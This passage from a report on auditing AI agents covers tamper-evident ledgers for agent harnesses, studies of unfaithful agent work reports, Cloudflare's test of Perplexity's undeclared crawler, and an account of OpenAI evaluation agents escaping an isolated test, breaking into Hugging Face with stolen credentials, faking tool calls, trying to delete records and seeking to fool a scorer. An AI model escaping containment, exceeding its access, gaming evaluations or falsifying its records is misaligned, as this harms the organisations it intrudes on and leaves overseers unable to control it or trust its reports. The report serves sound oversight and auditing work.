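Most AI agents break the first assumption, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies replay to groups of agents and requires a fixed model, seeded random choices and a server that processes one replay at a time for an exact repeat. Handling several requests together changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which can change the output. For models that a company hosts for many customers, Du and Chen rely on repeated replays and statistical confidence. The fifth assumption is also awkward, because an operator may not want to give competitors a copy of its agent.

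The exchange of signatures doesn't depend on how a model chose its message, so an agent's operator and a platform could adopt just that part. An auditor could then check each signed order against the grant instead of replaying the agent.

PeerReview detects a fault only if it affects a message that some correct node observes, so two dishonest parties can leave their messages to each other out of both logs. PeerReview also cannot tell whether a node truthfully reports what it learned from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Similarly, an agent may tell a traveller that the cheaper hotel was full when it wasn't, and still send, sign and log that message correctly.

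Certainty of detection is expensive. In a system of N nodes, of which a fraction φ may be faulty, each node needs about φN witnesses, and the number of messages grows with the square of N. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits the system to hundreds of nodes. If its users accept a small probability P that some node has only faulty witnesses, the number of witnesses per node falls to

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ,

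rounded up. With 1,000 nodes, up to a tenth of them faulty, and P set at 1 per cent, each node needs five witnesses instead of 100.

Later researchers have tried to reduce PeerReview's overhead. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) calls PeerReview the best-known way to hold nodes accountable in systems built only to survive crashes, but criticises its high communication and storage overhead and offers a method with less overhead for some of those systems. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PeerReview rebuilt on trusted network hardware.

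### From leftovers to a verdict

Matching produces a list of leftovers, but a customer usually wants to know whether a particular claim is true. In Zhao's teaching example, the firm whose agent emails documents states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it names no policy, period or records. In Zhao's terms, a claim is auditable only if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

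- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to get from named writers
- the rule for deciding.

The firm's statement then becomes a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. The policy allows such emails only under a grant that a person has already approved. This claim is narrower than the public statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

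Zhao's decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of them met the policy.
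- **Undecidable:** neither condition holds. The auditor must then name the missing record.

The case applies this rule to five sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings allow email to any address and include an approval step | Nothing about any email actually sent | Undecidable from this evidence |
| Email of 4 March: the agent, authorisation server and gateway agree on the recipient and hash | Met the policy | Not enough for support, since other emails remain unchecked |
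| Email of 6 March: someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
| A third email: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | No support or contradiction |
| A fourth email: the gateway lists it, but the agent's signed log doesn't | Undecidable, because the sender is unknown | No support or contradiction |

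The claim covers every email, so the email of 6 March is enough to disprove it if the gateway recorded the delivery accurately and the server's log is complete. Under those conditions, there was no grant for that email, whatever the month's other records show.

Supporting the claim requires much more. Suppose the gateway lists 400 emails and the auditor finds a valid grant for each one. These matches support the claim only if every relevant email had to pass through the gateway. If the agent could also use a private webmail account, it might have sent a 401st email without a grant, and the auditor's records would be identical. An agent's own log has the same limit, as Zhao's proof showed.

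The rule gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose records, because the verdict on that email would have been undecidable without the server's log for 6 March. Zhao reports the loss as a separate fault, which at least keeps it from going unnoticed. In *Audita*, Du and Chen take a related approach to blame, classing a message as certified if it passes every check, suspect if it fails one, and missing if it is absent but another record refers to it. Missing messages widen the range of responsibility that a party might bear, but they cannot raise the minimum for a party whose own messages all pass.

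A contradiction may also be harder to establish in practice because a real gateway can have a fault, so an auditor should investigate a single exception before relying on it. Even a genuine exception may matter little. One unapproved email among 10,000 disproves the claim that every email was approved, but a customer might still be satisfied with the firm's controls. Zhao leaves aside materiality, the auditing concept of whether an error is large enough to matter.

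Zhao ran no agent for this case, so it can't be used to estimate how often auditors would reach the right verdict. Zhao proposes testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened logs and scoring the auditors' verdicts.

The three verdicts also apply to the invented day at the booking site. Session D contradicts the claim that only admitted agents changed anything, if the arrival record is complete. The claim that B logged all its orders is undecidable until another record shows whether B sent the two cancellations. The claim that A logged every order it placed at the site is supported if the site's record of effects is accurate and complete and A had no other session there. The claim that C did nothing all day is undecidable, because C could have worked elsewhere without any trace in the site's records or its own log.

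## How often does a second record catch omissions and inventions in tests?

The booking site example was invented, so it cannot show how often comparing records exposes false ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues measured this on real runs of programming agents. They kept a second record outside the harness, falsified the harness's own records in known ways, and counted how many of the falsehoods the comparison revealed.

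### Five harnesses and an outside ledger

The researchers gave fourteen programming tasks to five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that should have changed nothing but still wrote data. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes per attempt, which gave 140 primary runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and later made 84 runs of three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

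A harness must call its model and act on the computer, so the researchers put a recorder at each point. One logged the requests to the model and its replies, and the other logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest hash.

Two checks compared the ledger with the harness's record. The *query* looks for omissions, which are messages in the ledger that are missing from the record. The *reverse check* looks for inventions or rewrites, which are messages in the record that are missing from the ledger. Messages are model replies, the content of tool calls and tool outputs, and only those with at least 20 characters count. This excludes short commands such as `cat TICKET.md`, including some that delete files. The ledger's list of processes would still include these commands,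 but neither check compares that list with the record.

### An audit of sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the five harnesses in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's source code in three separate passes, looking for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. It had to quote the file and line behind each judgement. None of the sixteen had such a record, though three had a partial version that a reader could use only by trusting the software that wrote it.

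The researchers then rated how well each framework's session record resists changes. Fourteen got the lowest rating because they either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted their records during normal work. The other two, aider and deepseek-harness, only added to theirs. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

A model did the judging, so the result depends on how well it read the code. Two people re-examined 33 of its judgements on other properties and together agreed with 26, just under the researchers' minimum of 80 per cent. Nobody rechecked the main finding by hand, but DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the whole audit and also found no framework with a record that an outsider could fully check.

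### Records that a harness falsified as it ran

For the first test of the ledger, the researchers modified aider to falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it invented a closing statement from the model saying that every test now passed. A hash chain over aider's record verified on all 28 runs, because it hashed whatever aider had written. The query found all 14 omissions, and the reverse check found all 14 inventions. Neither check reported anything on the 28 honest aider records from the primary runs.

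This was the easiest test in the study. Each falsehood was a complete message, and aider's records are short because each run had a single exchange with the user. The hash chain was also certain to fail.

### What readers notice without a second record

An operator without a ledger might ask an expert or another AI model to judge whether the record looks right. Dai and colleagues tested three models in this role: Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each received the harness's record, along with the failing test's output before the run and the final code changes, which the researchers had added. Claude named the software fault correctly in 91 per cent of the primary runs, Gemini in 74 per cent and DeepSeek in 81 per cent. With only the final code, the figures were 17, 14 and 3 per cent, in the same order.

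The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote passages that supported its answer and state whether each passage rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Gemini claimed this for 96 per cent of its quotations, but only 41 per cent qualified under the researchers' rules. Claude came closest, claiming it for 87 per cent when 69 per cent qualified. Even the quotations that qualified often came from tool output that the harness had saved and could have changed. Only 16 to 22 per cent of quotations came from material the harness had not written, all of it in the two added files.

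The researchers then made altered copies of 115 primary records. They deleted an entry from 46, rewrote one in 28 and added a false one to 41. The readers judged altered and clean copies in separate sessions. Twenty human volunteers also took part. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
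| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean copies. The panel of human volunteers found 19 of the 41 inventions, 16 of the 46 omissions and 7 of the 28 rewrites. Its members were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional auditors might do better.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent becomes a problem when few records are false. Suppose an auditor gives Claude 10,000 records, of which 100 are false. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about 49 of the false records and about 515 of the 9,900 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

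Omissions are especially hard to notice from the record alone. The researchers asked Claude whether the falsified aider records were faithful accounts of their runs. It rejected all 14 records with the invented statement, which mentioned a test run whose output was nowhere in the record. It rejected only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, so its answers were little help in finding omissions.

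### The ledger on altered records

Other tests of the ledger used the same kinds of alteration as the modified aider but were harder. The table lists all the tests, from least to most like an auditor's situation.

| Test | Falsehoods reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifying its record as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the primary runs | 98 of 115 | Not comparable, since the checks could see the originals |
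| Altered copies from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115 |
| Altered copies from the GPT-5.5 runs, with rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the primary runs, the checks could compare each altered copy with its clean original, which a real auditor would not have. Of the 17 falsehoods the checks missed, 15 were in SWE-agent's records, where the researchers ran only the query.

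The DeepSeek records removed that advantage. The researchers had written their rules for splitting records into messages without using these records, and the checks examined each copy on its own. The checks caught 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions. Three of the five missed inventions were copies of text already in the ledger. The other two were in parts of the record that the rules did not cover, including a user's prompt.

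The false alarms on this set fell from 37 to one only with the exemptions the researchers wrote after reading the records. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of the 37.

Dai and colleagues therefore fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first GPT-5.5 run. Under those rules, the checks reported 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. A check that never flagged anything would get the same result, so the researchers also compared those records with the ledgers of runs on different tasks, and the reverse check flagged all 84.

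The one missed rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run, which never went back to the model. This could matter a great deal in practice, because a harness designed to pass off a failed repair as a success would probably change exactly that line. The ledger's other side can help by recording the program's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded.

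The researchers later added cline and opencode under the same rules, and the reverse check again flagged no clean records. The count of 52 out of 56 falsehoods includes a correction. The scoring program they had registered beforehand misread opencode's exported database and found only three of its eight omissions. After they decoded the export, the query found all eight, which raised the total from 47 to 52.

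### What zero of 84 allows

Zero false alarms in 84 records do not establish a rate of zero. If the true false-alarm rate is p, and each record is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 84 records is

(1 − p)⁸⁴.

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.035.

The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3.5 per cent, meaning that a higher true rate would have produced a clean result less than one time in twenty. The result is still consistent with an operator seeing about 350 false alarms in 10,000 honest runs. Including the 56 later runs lowers the bound to about 2.1 per cent, or roughly 210 false alarms.

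The runs are not fully independent, because each harness attempted each task twice. If the two attempts always gave the same result, the 84 runs would amount to 42 trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 6.9 per cent.

The 84 clean records are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, the upper bound, from one of 0.1 per cent, and the difference affects how much an auditor can conclude from a flag. In the earlier case of 10,000 records with 100 false ones, the checks would find about 97 of the false records at the rate in the GPT-5.5 test. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, they would also flag about 347 honest records, so only about 22 per cent of the flags would be correct. At 0.1 per cent, they would flag about ten honest records, and more than 90 per cent of the flags would be correct.

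### The tool calls that SWE-agent left out

The zero also applies only to the reverse check. The query reported findings on 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent. These findings were real omissions: the dropped tool calls described earlier, which the researchers had not planned to look for and first noticed when they ran the query on the unaltered records.

In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent to SWE-agent are missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they arrived together and 14 because of an argument in the call. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. SWE-agent included a notice of each rejection in its next request to the model, so the model had this information, but a later reader of the record would not.

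The number of records that would have misled a reader varied with the model. Of SWE-agent's 28 records in each set, there were 4 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator can therefore make its log less complete by changing the model, without changing the harness.

The rejected calls had no effects, so a platform comparing the log with its own record of effects would have found nothing wrong. An investigator who wants to know about attempts as well as completed actions would need a record of the traffic between harness and model.

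A harness can also cause an agent to report a result that no tool produced. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers from commercial models in runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and its final answer in the same reply. The harness checked for a final answer first and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained only the model's prediction of the tool's result. The model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs under this harness and in 93.5 per cent through its native tool-calling interface.

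### Attempts to defeat the ledger

A harness could put the same false information in its record and in its messages to the model, in which case the ledger's copy of the model traffic would contain it too. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying mini-swe-agent to replace a failing test's output with a passing one before the model saw it. The falsification took effect in 11 of 14 runs. A ledger that covered only model traffic would have missed all 11, but a separate check of the programs' exit codes caught every one and raised no false alarms on 14 runs without falsification.

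DeepSeek V4 Pro, the AI model described earlier, made 100 attempts in two rounds to get false entries past the matching rules. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but none of the 35 that repeated a genuine message. The repaired version of the stricter rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

These results hold only if the harness cannot write to the ledger or contact the model without going through the recorder. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced both conditions by giving each recorder its own database account and letting the harness reach the network only through the recorder. They did not enforce either condition in the primary runs, but they found no harness that had violated one.

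The operator could still rewrite the ledger, but could not change the model provider's own copy of the calls. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. For the later cline and opencode runs, which received the model's replies piece by piece, the researchers could retrieve copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so an auditor could not confirm the other 158 this way.

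The ledger took 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the recorder kept each version. Without those repeated versions it would need 1.08 times as much. Passing each model call through the recorder added about a millisecond.

### Replications and similar tests

No independent replication of *Hearsay* appears to have been published. The paper is a preprint, but the researchers registered their predictions before running the experiments and released their code and data. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held exactly as written. The researchers were the only operator in the study, and its seven-minute programming tasks may not resemble the work of an agent that runs for days, restarts several times and passes tasks to other agents. No agent entered another organisation's platform, so the study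 could not test how reliably arrival records match action logs.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tests NabaOS, a system that checks each of an agent's claims against receipts for its tool calls. NabaOS detected 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls, because an invented call refers to a receipt that does not exist. It also detected 91.3 per cent of false claims that a search had found nothing, because the receipt records the number of results. For example, a receipt showing twelve results would disprove an agent's claim that no hotels were available. Detection fell to 82.3 per cent when the agent presented its own inference as something a tool had returned.

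*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a related weakness in its monitor, which could detect inventions that conflicted with the tools' output but largely missed those based on incomplete data. If a hotel search returned only its first page and the agent called a room on that page the cheapest in town, the claim would be consistent with everything the agent had received.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with the logs of real programming sessions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. Their program, FaithDetector, compares a report with the log and scored 93 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same AI model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the log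 and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector depends on an accurate log. If a harness had dropped a tool call, as SWE-agent did, the program might treat a true statement about that call as unsupported.

### Why a short report is not a concealed one

An agent's closing report is much less complete than its log. A collection of 5,851 real coding sessions includes the agent mentioned earlier, which reported passing tests although it had only read and searched files. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports left out 90.6 per cent of the agent's actions on average. A model given only the report reconstructed about a fifth of the log.

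Most of this omission occurs because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims. If each claim described one action, even an honest report of that length would leave out 55 of the 59, or 93 per cent. A report that mentioned every action would be about as long as the log and of little use as a summary.

Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions that went wrong, leaving out about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when a developer later changed or removed code that the agent had written. If agents left out actions to hide bad work, the gap should be much larger. It is also too small to identify a suspicious session. Reports were less reliable about the order of events when an agent departed from its plan, because they tended to follow the original plan more closely than the actions it had taken. The data cannot show whether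 the agent intended this.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that an agent can write a brief report without trying to hide anything. They asked 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0 per cent correctly, while the same model with the full record answered 92.7 per cent correctly. The agents themselves answered 93.6 per cent correctly when asked directly, so they could usually supply what their reports had left out.

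A supervisor still has to know what to ask. In one of these tasks, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, found that some users might get a server error after changing their password and then visiting from another device. Its reports never mentioned this, so a supervisor who had read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

Studies also differ in what they count as an unsupported claim. In a hand-checked sample from the larger collection, only 36 per cent of claims had a supporting action in the log. Yang and colleagues used the same source of sessions but found a problem in only 37 per cent of whole reports. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it.

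An auditor should compare a platform's record with the agent's action log and treat the closing report as a summary. Comparing the record with the report would show many actions as missing even for honest agents.

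## What did records reveal when agents entered real websites and systems?

Dai and colleagues ran both the harness and the ledger in their tests, so they could make the two records comparable in advance. When an agent visits a real website, the site and the agent's operator keep separate records, often with no shared session number. Someone has to work out which organisations' records belong together before anyone can match individual actions.

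### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In 2025, some customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, complained that Perplexity could still reach their content after they had tried to block it. Perplexity is an AI service that answers questions using web pages. The customers had disallowed it in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch, and had blocked requests under its two declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

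A visitor gives its name in the user agent, a line of text sent with each web request. Unlike a signed request, this line needs no key, so a site's arrival record contains whatever name the visitor chose.

In a test described in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could find from public sources. It forbade all automated visits in each site's robots.txt and blocked the crawler names Perplexity declares. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about their contents.

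Cloudflare's arrival record in this test listed a visitor that appeared to be an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, which could have been anyone. Perplexity's answers served as the second record because they contained material from pages that almost nobody else knew existed. Cloudflare could match the two records by content, without a shared identifier. Its post doesn't include the request logs or the times of the questions, so readers cannot check whether each answer followed a particular visit, or how soon.

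Cloudflare also reported 20 to 25 million daily requests under the declared name Perplexity-User and 3 to 6 million that it attributed to Perplexity under the generic browser name. On those figures, undeclared requests made up 11 to 23 per cent of the total. They reached tens of thousands of domains. For these counts, Cloudflare identified the visitor through machine learning and network signals rather than planted pages, and it did not publish the method in enough detail for others to test.

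Perplexity disputed the traffic figures, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to Perplexity 3 to 6 million unrelated daily requests from Browserbase, which runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, and that its own agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something, and only the pages needed to answer. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* reports that Perplexity also called Cloudflare "more flair than cloud".

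The Browserbase explanation could account for the traffic figures but not for the answers about the test domains. Daring Fireball (2025) objected that Perplexity had not explained why it would switch to a generic browser name after a site refused its declared ones. Cloudflare and Perplexity could both be partly right if some of Perplexity's visits went through Browserbase. To check this, one would compare Cloudflare's records with Browserbase's records of which customer opened each session.

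As a control, Cloudflare put the same questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI's declared visitor read robots.txt and stopped, and no other visitor came after it. Cloudflare then removed the ban from the file and showed ChatGPT a page refusing access instead, and ChatGPT stopped again. This makes the result more convincing, because it shows that a service that respected the refusal could pass the test.

Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells tools that detect and block automated visitors, and it told customers in its post that those tools already stopped the undeclared requests. A month earlier, it had announced that it would block AI companies from collecting pages without permission, and it had begun letting websites charge them for access. It also removed Perplexity from its list of verified visitors based on its own findings. An outsider could repeat the test cheaply with a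 few new domains, but Cloudflare expected Perplexity's behaviour to change as soon as the post appeared, so a later test that found no undeclared requests would not show that the original result was wrong.

### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and has the same permissions as the customer.

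The arrival record is harder to interpret here than in Cloudflare's test. The agent works inside the customer's signed-in account, so Amazon's record correctly identifies the principal and the account that placed the order. An auditor could match every order to a session and a payment without learning whether a person or a program had placed it. If Perplexity kept records of its agent's work, the two companies could compare their records order by order to see which orders came from Comet.

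In March 2026 the court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet's use of Amazon customers' accounts, and an appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither order decided the case, and its status may have changed since.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), analysts used an AI model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. They could list the credentials the agents had touched, but they did not know which model had driven the agents or who had been running it.

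The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. In its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users and later those of Hugging Face's own systems. A record of accepted credentials would therefore have pointed to customers and internal machines. The table shows what each company knew and when.

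| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents first reach the internet during the evaluation |
| 9 | The first action it later recovered | |
| 11 | Agents enter its production systems | |
| 13 | Locks the agents out; the last recovered action | |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
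| 19 | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and warns Hugging Face |
| 21 | | Discloses publicly that its models were involved |

The credentials provided the first link on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found them while examining files from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. It then reported that its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

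Two credentials, a server address and an account appeared in both investigations, which was enough to connect them. None of these identified an individual agent or session. The connection came eleven days after the first recovered action, a week after the last and four days after the public disclosure.

The delay could easily have been longer. The 19 July alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that, by OpenAI's account, was not part of the chain leading to Hugging Face. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a possible victim itself. Hugging Face's disclosure listed no server addresses or accounts that an outside operator could have looked up in its own logs. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed OpenAI's address.

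OpenAI also had relevant records before the intrusion began. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July a second alert led to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Those in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Another log would have helped only if someone had drawn the right conclusion from it.

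### What the figure of 17,600 actions counts

Many accounts of the intrusion mention 17,600 actions, a figure from the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. According to the passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face was "able to recover" about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

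The figure of 17,600 counts only recovered actions, so the true total may be higher. It also covers the whole campaign, not just hostile commands that Hugging Face's systems received. The first actions date from two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face matched some of the recovered material to answers the agents had submitted in their evaluation.

Most of the detail came from the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base and correlated with its own platform logs. The agents had administrator rights on that machine, so its logs were not independent of them. The platform logs were independent, so an action that appears in both sets has much better support than one known only from the agents' machine. The published summary does not give the number of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face found in both.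 According to the summary, Hugging Face could decipher most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted material.

### How many agents took part

Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", but investigators with access to OpenAI's records counted about 700 agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days spent at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They count each run of a model on a task as one agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these runs, of which about 1,200 exchanged messages on the internal server. About 700 of those then took part in the attack.

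Both descriptions can be right, because they depend on what counts as one agent. Hundreds of runs shared credentials and worked from the same outside machine, so Hugging Face had little basis for telling them apart, but OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Surviving record | Keeper | What investigators had | Known gaps |
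|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on an outside machine | Recovered by Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Agents controlled the machine; some material remains undeciphered |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Entries from its data-processing machines and its programming interface | Number of matches with the agents' logs unpublished |
| Agents' message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
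| Transcripts of agents' runs | OpenAI | About 1,300, including the models' written reasoning | Most lack some activity; no times for individual actions |

Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of it, partly because some agents' working environments had restarted. With a sample of 100, the margin of error for a figure near 90 per cent is about six percentage points either way.

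### What nobody could reconstruct

The exact time of most actions is missing. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated when individual actions happened and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Hugging Face's timeline gives times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Anyone matching individual actions across the two companies' records would have to rely mainly on the content of each command, because several agents often tried the same thing at about the same time.

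The published accounts do not report such a pairing. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI's investigation process was outside their remit. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, but they say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI validate its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026). The case that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion is strong, since the credentials, the server address and the agents' transcripts all support it. The public still cannot see how many of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions have a counterpart in OpenAI's transcripts, or how many actions in the transcripts left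 no trace at Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the internal server. OpenAI told them the change had erased the messages on the earlier board. But OpenAI's own report says it preserved the old server's storage, so it is unclear whether those messages still exist.

The investigators also could not rule out tampering. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, though every example the investigators found was small and easy to spot. They saw agents try to delete messages from the board but found no successful attempt. However, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. If an outsider had taken a checkpoint of the server's contents on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether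 anyone changed the attack-period messages during the following week.

Another weakness was that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

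Matching the records could establish which files an agent opened but not why it wanted them, and accounts of the motive differ. From the recovered actions, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had the same kind of transcripts but still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

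### Services Australia

In the Services Australia case, too, the operator told the platform about the visit. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's welfare and health payments. OpenAI discovered the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The order of discovery does not show that the portal's records were deficient. The portal may have logged the visit under an account or network address that looked ordinary, which gave the agency no reason to examine the record. It may have flagged the visit without being able to trace it to OpenAI, as happened at Hugging Face, or it may have kept no record. If the log still exists, the agency can look up the time OpenAI gave and compare the pages requested with OpenAI's account. If the portal deletes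 its logs after 60 days, the entry was gone before the notice arrived, and the only account of what the agents did is OpenAI's.

### Sharing identifiers sooner

No platform's record in these cases named the agent's operator in a form that the platform could verify. Cloudflare recognised Perplexity from the content of its answers, but had to plant pages in advance to do so. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents through stolen credentials, which was possible only because OpenAI's agents happened to leave the credentials where OpenAI's responders would find them.

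Hugging Face and OpenAI could have made the same match earlier by sharing their findings. Companies are understandably reluctant to publish stolen credentials or name another firm's server during an investigation, but they could exchange hashes of the credentials instead. Unlike a birth date or a price, a long random credential is practically impossible to guess from its hash, so a company would learn only whether it had seen the same one. Even this would have worked only once OpenAI had recovered the credentials from its agents' files on 20 July.

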